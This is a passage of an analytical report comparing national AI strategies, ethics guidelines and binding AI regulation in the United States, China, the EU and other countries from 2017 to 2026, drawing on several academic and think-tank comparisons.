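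The Diplomat's argument is convincing about aims but less so about methods. ChinaTalk expects ambitious officials across China to study AI Plus for hints of what Beijing wants, whereas the American plan is a list of recommendations that the White House still has to negotiate with other agencies and levels of government. Yet the American text is more detailed about which bureaucratic procedures to use, which is the opposite of what the usual contrast between Chinese central direction and American reliance on the market predicts.

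Comparisons of the 2025 plans also depend on which Chinese document is used. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* compares the American plan with China's Action Plan on Global Governance of AI, released three days later, and finds that the American plan emphasizes rivalry and the Chinese plan diplomacy. AI Plus is mostly about the domestic economy, and ChinaTalk found one mention of national security in it, compared with 24 in the American plan.

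### A test on 56 strategies

In *How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 article for the LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers tested whether countries follow an American, European or Chinese model. They scored the text of 56 countries' latest strategies on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries with similar profiles.

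None of the three models appeared as a group. The United States was in a group with Britain and Australia, but also with Brazil, Bangladesh, Italy and Sweden. France and Germany were in a group with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. China's group included India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore. Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers think the familiar labels mislead because they describe different things. "European regulation" is about how to govern AI, "American innovation" is about what AI should achieve, and the Chinese label mixes the two.

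Their result is good evidence against the idea of three blocs, but weaker evidence about the roles of state and market, because none of the eight themes covers who makes the decisions. Chinese and Japanese officials can write about growth and public services in similar proportions and still treat companies very differently. The name of the American group, "Growth-oriented (Climate + Data)", fits Trump's plan poorly, since Just Security describes that plan as dismissing environmental concerns. Antoine and Chalmers warn that the choice of document matters. They used the Action Plan for the United States, and using the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 instead would have classified the country differently.

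### Plans and results

If central direction worked better than reliance on the market, China should have gained on the United States after 2017. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, compared the two countries and the European Union in 2019 and 2021, dividing 100 points among them based on about 30 measures of talent, research, development, hardware, adoption and data.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2021, adjusted for size of labour force |
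|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.2 | 44.6 | 58.0 |
| China | 32.3 | 32.0 | 17.8 |
| European Union | 23.5 | 23.3 | 24.2 |

The American lead over China grew slightly, from 11.9 to 12.6 points, although China improved its position in more than half of the updated measures. The think tank gave heavy weight to venture capital and private equity, where the United States was far ahead. Adjusting for the labour force puts the EU above China, so the ranking depends heavily on the method.

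These scores can't show that the American approach worked better either. Several of the main figures date from 2019, when the Initiative had barely begun, and the United States already had a clear lead before Trump signed the order. Ding's March 2018 index gave the United States 33% of the world's AI capabilities and China 17%.

More recent figures also give little support to the idea that the form of a plan decides the outcome. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum (2026) put the combined share of the United States and China at about 65% of global investment in AI and the industries that supply it. The figure doesn't show which of the two is ahead, but it puts two countries with supposedly opposite systems far ahead of all others. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts more than 60 countries with a national AI strategy,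 but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated investment in computing.

Many strategies also overlook what a country already has. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares 117 policy documents with countries' positions in the AI supply chain. It finds that governments tend to name finished products such as language models and miss the materials, chip design, packaging and networking equipment behind them. Vietnamese companies hold only one of the positions the report records, but Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Vietnam's options therefore depend partly on foreign companies, which its government can attract but does not control.

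## Ethics, rights and regulation

All six governments named some ethical aim, although comparisons of the strategies usually associate ethics with Europe. Any real difference therefore lies in what the governments did about those aims. Some only stated values, others also published guidelines or set up an advisory body, and a few made binding rules that companies can be punished for breaking.

### Section 6 of the American order

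Trump's order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019), repeatedly mentions civil liberties, privacy and "American values" but doesn't define those values. Under its last section, nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government. The practical instructions, in section 6, are to produce a plan for technical standards and a memorandum on regulation.

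The standards plan that Trump requested from NIST was mostly about American influence. NIST had to list the AI standards the government needed, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities for American leadership in them. The standards were meant to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems", but Trump did not ask NIST to cover civil liberties.

The Office of Management and Budget sent its memorandum *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) to every federal agency, including independent regulators. It covers AI used outside the federal government and lists ten principles for agencies to consider: public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness, transparency, safety, and coordination between agencies.

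The budget office's warnings against regulation were more strongly worded than these principles. It said agencies "must avoid" measures that needlessly hamper innovation and must not hold AI to "an impossibly high standard". Before proposing a rule, an agency had to identify the problem, check whether existing law or private action already dealt with it, and estimate the costs and benefits of each alternative, in money where possible.

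Agencies also had to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. If self-driving cars crashed less often than human drivers, for example, the remaining crashes would not justify a ban. This reasoning works well for accidents, which can be counted, but is harder to apply to a loss of privacy. The budget office did allow agencies to describe such losses in words.

An agency that decided against a new rule could issue guidance, rely on voluntary standards, or run pilot programmes that exempted companies from existing rules. Regulators had until 17 May 2021, four months into Joe Biden's presidency, to submit and publish plans that listed their legal powers over AI, the regulatory barriers that companies and others had identified, and any rules they were considering. The memorandum put duties on agencies but none on companies. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI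 harms* called it reasoned and nuanced, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

### Ethics and social control in the 2017 plan

China's State Council was more specific than Trump about what it would regulate and when. In DigiChina's translation, the 2017 plan scheduled the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas for 2020. The first AI laws and a capacity to assess and control AI's safety were to follow by 2025, and a more complete system of laws and norms by 2030.

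The State Council also asked for research into civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing who is responsible for what an AI system does, and a code of conduct for designers. It wanted safety laws for self-driving cars and service robots first. It also wanted regulators to supervise both the design and use of algorithms, and to punish data abuse and privacy violations. These measures had a commercial purpose too, as the laws were meant to "promote the development of AI" and allow new technology to spread quickly.

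But China's 2017 plan also promotes uses of AI that European guidelines treat as dangers. Under public safety, it calls for video analysis, biometric identification, and monitoring platforms for community management, criminal investigations and counter-terrorism. It also proposes combining AI with blockchain to build a new social credit system. The State Council expected such uses to support "social governance" and stability. The plan's measures against privacy violations do not mention the police.

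Chinese institutions met the 2020 target for ethical norms early. In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles, and an expert committee under the science ministry published national governance principles. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) compared the national principles with the EU's and found that both promote fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and transparency. The two sides differed in how they meant to apply these principles, with China taking a more collective view and Europe a more individual one.

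### Guidelines and advisers in Europe and Canada

The European principles in that comparison came from a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in June 2018. Their Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions. The experts turned these into seven requirements. People must be able to oversee an AI system, and the system must be safe and reliable, protect personal data and be open about how it works. It must also treat different groups fairly and benefit society and the environment, and someone must answer for its results.

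A checklist helps developers apply the requirements, but following them is voluntary. Some of the experts complained that the text was vague and blamed the large number of industry representatives in the group.

Macron made a more concrete promise in March 2018, when he said that the French state would by default publish the code of the algorithms it uses, starting with the one for university admissions. The government published the central code that May, but not the criteria individual universities used to rank applicants.

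Britain set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government but had no power to make or enforce rules. In Canada, CIFAR's AI and Society programme paid for workshops and working groups on the ethical, legal and economic effects of AI. In 2019 the Canadian government issued a binding directive requiring federal departments to assess the impact of automated decisions, but the directive was separate from the 2017 strategy and did not apply to companies.

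When the strategies were new, Europe was ahead mainly in the detail of its guidelines, and only China had set dates for binding rules.

### Three comparisons of ethical aims

Researchers at the University of Oxford compared these governments in pairs. *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) examines what kind of society the EU and the United States wanted AI to serve, how far each was living up to that aim, and whether the two could cooperate. The researchers accepted that countries may reasonably have different aims, provided these rest on values such as democracy, justice, privacy and human rights.

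Researchers who compared EU and US AI policy judged the EU's domestic approach "ethically superior" because it puts citizens' rights first, whereas the American approach prioritizes national competitiveness. Their main criticism of the United States was that it left companies to regulate themselves. They also found "American values" poorly defined, since a White House website counted privacy among them while the 2019 order listed it separately.

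They also criticized the EU on many points. Its policies left out the emissions from training AI models, gave little space to harms to society as a whole, and contained almost nothing on military AI, for which the Pentagon had adopted ethical principles in February 2020. EU research money had also gone to law enforcement projects that might threaten fundamental rights.

The judgement in the EU's favour depended partly on the AI Act, which had been proposed by the Commission in April 2021 but not yet adopted. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that negotiations could still change it. Without the Act, the EU had voluntary guidelines and its data protection law, which is binding but was not written for AI.

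In their second comparison, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (2021), Roberts, Cowls and colleagues examined each side's main aims, how it promotes AI in the public and private sectors, and who is supposed to benefit. They found that China mainly pursues innovation, with a more recent emphasis on "common prosperity", while the EU pursues ethical outcomes by protecting fundamental rights. They thought each could learn from the other and made recommendations to both.

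Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, completed the triangle. They analysed 16 American documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, four Chinese national documents and 28 local ones. Software identified each document's most distinctive words by a measure called tf-idf, which in its standard form is

weight of a word = (its frequency in the document) × log(N / n)

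where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every document gets a weight of zero, however often it is used.

Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi also compared how often words appeared in documents from different presidencies. They concluded that Trump's documents used fewer ethical terms than Obama's, but the differences they report are mainly a fall in technical words such as "AI" and "system" and a rise in words such as "American" and "leadership". A second comparison supports their point better. Two documents that Congress produced during Trump's term used ethical terms significantly more often than his 2019 order.

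Hine and Floridi criticised the American and Chinese governments for using values as slogans. In their view, "American values" was a nationalistic rallying cry that really meant the free market and American innovation. In December 2020 Trump signed a second order, on "trustworthy" AI in the federal government, but they found that its aim was to win the public's trust so that agencies could use more AI. They could not reconcile the references to harmony and human values in Chinese principles with the AI-supported profiling and detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang. They noted that Chinese surveillance systems are set to miss as few suspects as possible, which means that the systems also flag more innocent people.

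Hine and Floridi traced these differences to the Protestant work ethic in the United States and to Confucianism in China. This is the weakest part of their argument, because American policy changed a good deal across three presidents who shared the same cultural background, and Hine and Floridi conceded that the Chinese government does not simply embody Confucianism. They did not consider the two countries' aims incompatible and wanted both governments to discuss which values they share.

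### Innovation and empty promises

The case for light rules is that regulation has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. A rule written for current technology may later block a safer product, and large companies can afford lawyers that small ones cannot. A survey cited by Roberts and colleagues found that more than half of small companies were not complying with the EU's data protection law in 2019, a year after it took effect.

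Even without AI laws, companies in the United States face legal limits on how they use AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The EU and the US two different approaches to AI governance* describes the American method as applying existing law to AI and adding non-binding guidance. In 2021, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, warned companies that its ban on unfair practices covers racially biased algorithms.

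Roberts and colleagues replied that clear rules can also help innovation, because companies then know what is allowed. The American lead in private investment does not show whether rules help or hinder innovation, because it began before both the 2020 memorandum and the EU's AI law.

Organisations can also misuse ethical principles. Floridi describes "ethics washing", which is taking superficial measures to look ethical; "ethics shopping", which is choosing whichever principles justify what one already does; and "ethics lobbying", which is using talk of ethics to delay regulation. Roberts and colleagues saw these risks mainly in American companies, but they apply to any government whose strategy relies on principles.

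In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies published in English from 2017 to 2025, counting updated versions separately, and recorded whether each goal, method and principle was present. Ethical use of AI appeared in 68 strategies, almost as many as the 71 that supported AI research. Only 23 had human rights as a goal. Public consultation and a focus on laws and regulation each appeared in fewer than 30, and respect for human dignity appeared in fewer than 35.

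Benjamin Faveri and Brie Bhasin conclude that governments agree on ethical language but still differ on rights and participation, which risks ethics washing. Part of the gap between 68 and 23 may come from Faveri and Bhasin's coding of ethical use as a principle and human rights as a goal. A strategy that treats human rights as one principle among several could therefore count towards the 68 but not the 23. The low figures for consultation and legislation matter more, because these are ways of putting principles into practice.

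Faveri and Bhasin's results for Europe don't fit the usual contrast well. EU member states mentioned human rights as a goal more often than the Commission did in its own strategy. The Commission prioritized diversity and inclusion, which most member states neglected. However, Faveri and Bhasin coded only strategies, and the EU protects rights mostly through law.

### Binding rules since 2022

China made binding rules for AI companies before the EU did:

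| Applied from | Government | Subject | A main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | China | Recommendation algorithms | Let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| January 2023 | China | Synthetic media | Label realistic AI-generated images, sound and video |
| August 2023 | China | Generative AI for the public | Pass a security assessment if the service can influence public opinion |
| January 2024, until January 2025 | United States | Largest AI models | Report safety tests to the government |
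| February 2025 | EU | Banned uses | Stop practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | EU | General-purpose models | Document the model and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce risks |
| September 2025 | China | AI-generated content | Mark it visibly and in the file's data |

The State Council thus roughly kept to its 2017 schedule, although by the end of 2025 China had regulations on particular uses of AI but no general AI law. The rules protect both users and the government. In the August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms, which Hine and Floridi call paternalistic, regulators forbade companies to encourage addiction or upset social order. The 2023 rules ban discrimination and require generated content to reflect core socialist values. They apply to services offered to the public and do little to limit the police surveillance that the 2017 plan encouraged.

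The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that selects job applicants. Chatbots and deepfakes need only be recognisable as AI, and most other systems face no new duties. The highest fine is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, up from 6% in the 2021 draft.

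The final text of the EU AI Act also addresses some of Roberts and colleagues' criticisms of the draft. People can complain to a regulator, and developers must document the energy use of general-purpose models and check the most powerful ones for risks to society as a whole. Military AI is still exempt, and most providers of high-risk systems still assess their own compliance.

The requirements for high-risk systems are the core of the Act and the slowest part to take effect. Most were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The technical standards were not ready, and the Commission also wanted to reduce costs for companies, as the argument that light rules help innovation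 had gained support in Brussels too.

American policy has changed with each president. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and told agencies to protect civil rights when AI is used. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed another, which told agencies to undo any actions they had taken under Biden's order that hindered American AI dominance.

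With no general federal law on AI, the states began to write their own. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which set up a task force of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety and on the states' own use of AI.

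This had a precedent in the 2020 memorandum, in which the budget office told agencies they could use their powers against inconsistent or burdensome state laws. Trump's position on discrimination, however, had changed. Fairness and non-discrimination was one of the ten principles of 2020, but in the 2025 order he cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of states forcing "ideological bias" into AI models.

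In June 2026 Trump returned to the safety of the most powerful models, this time because they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, his order creates a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework through which developers can give the government early access to their models. The framework is voluntary, whereas Biden had made reporting compulsory, and the order bars the government from using the framework to require a licence or approval before a model is released.
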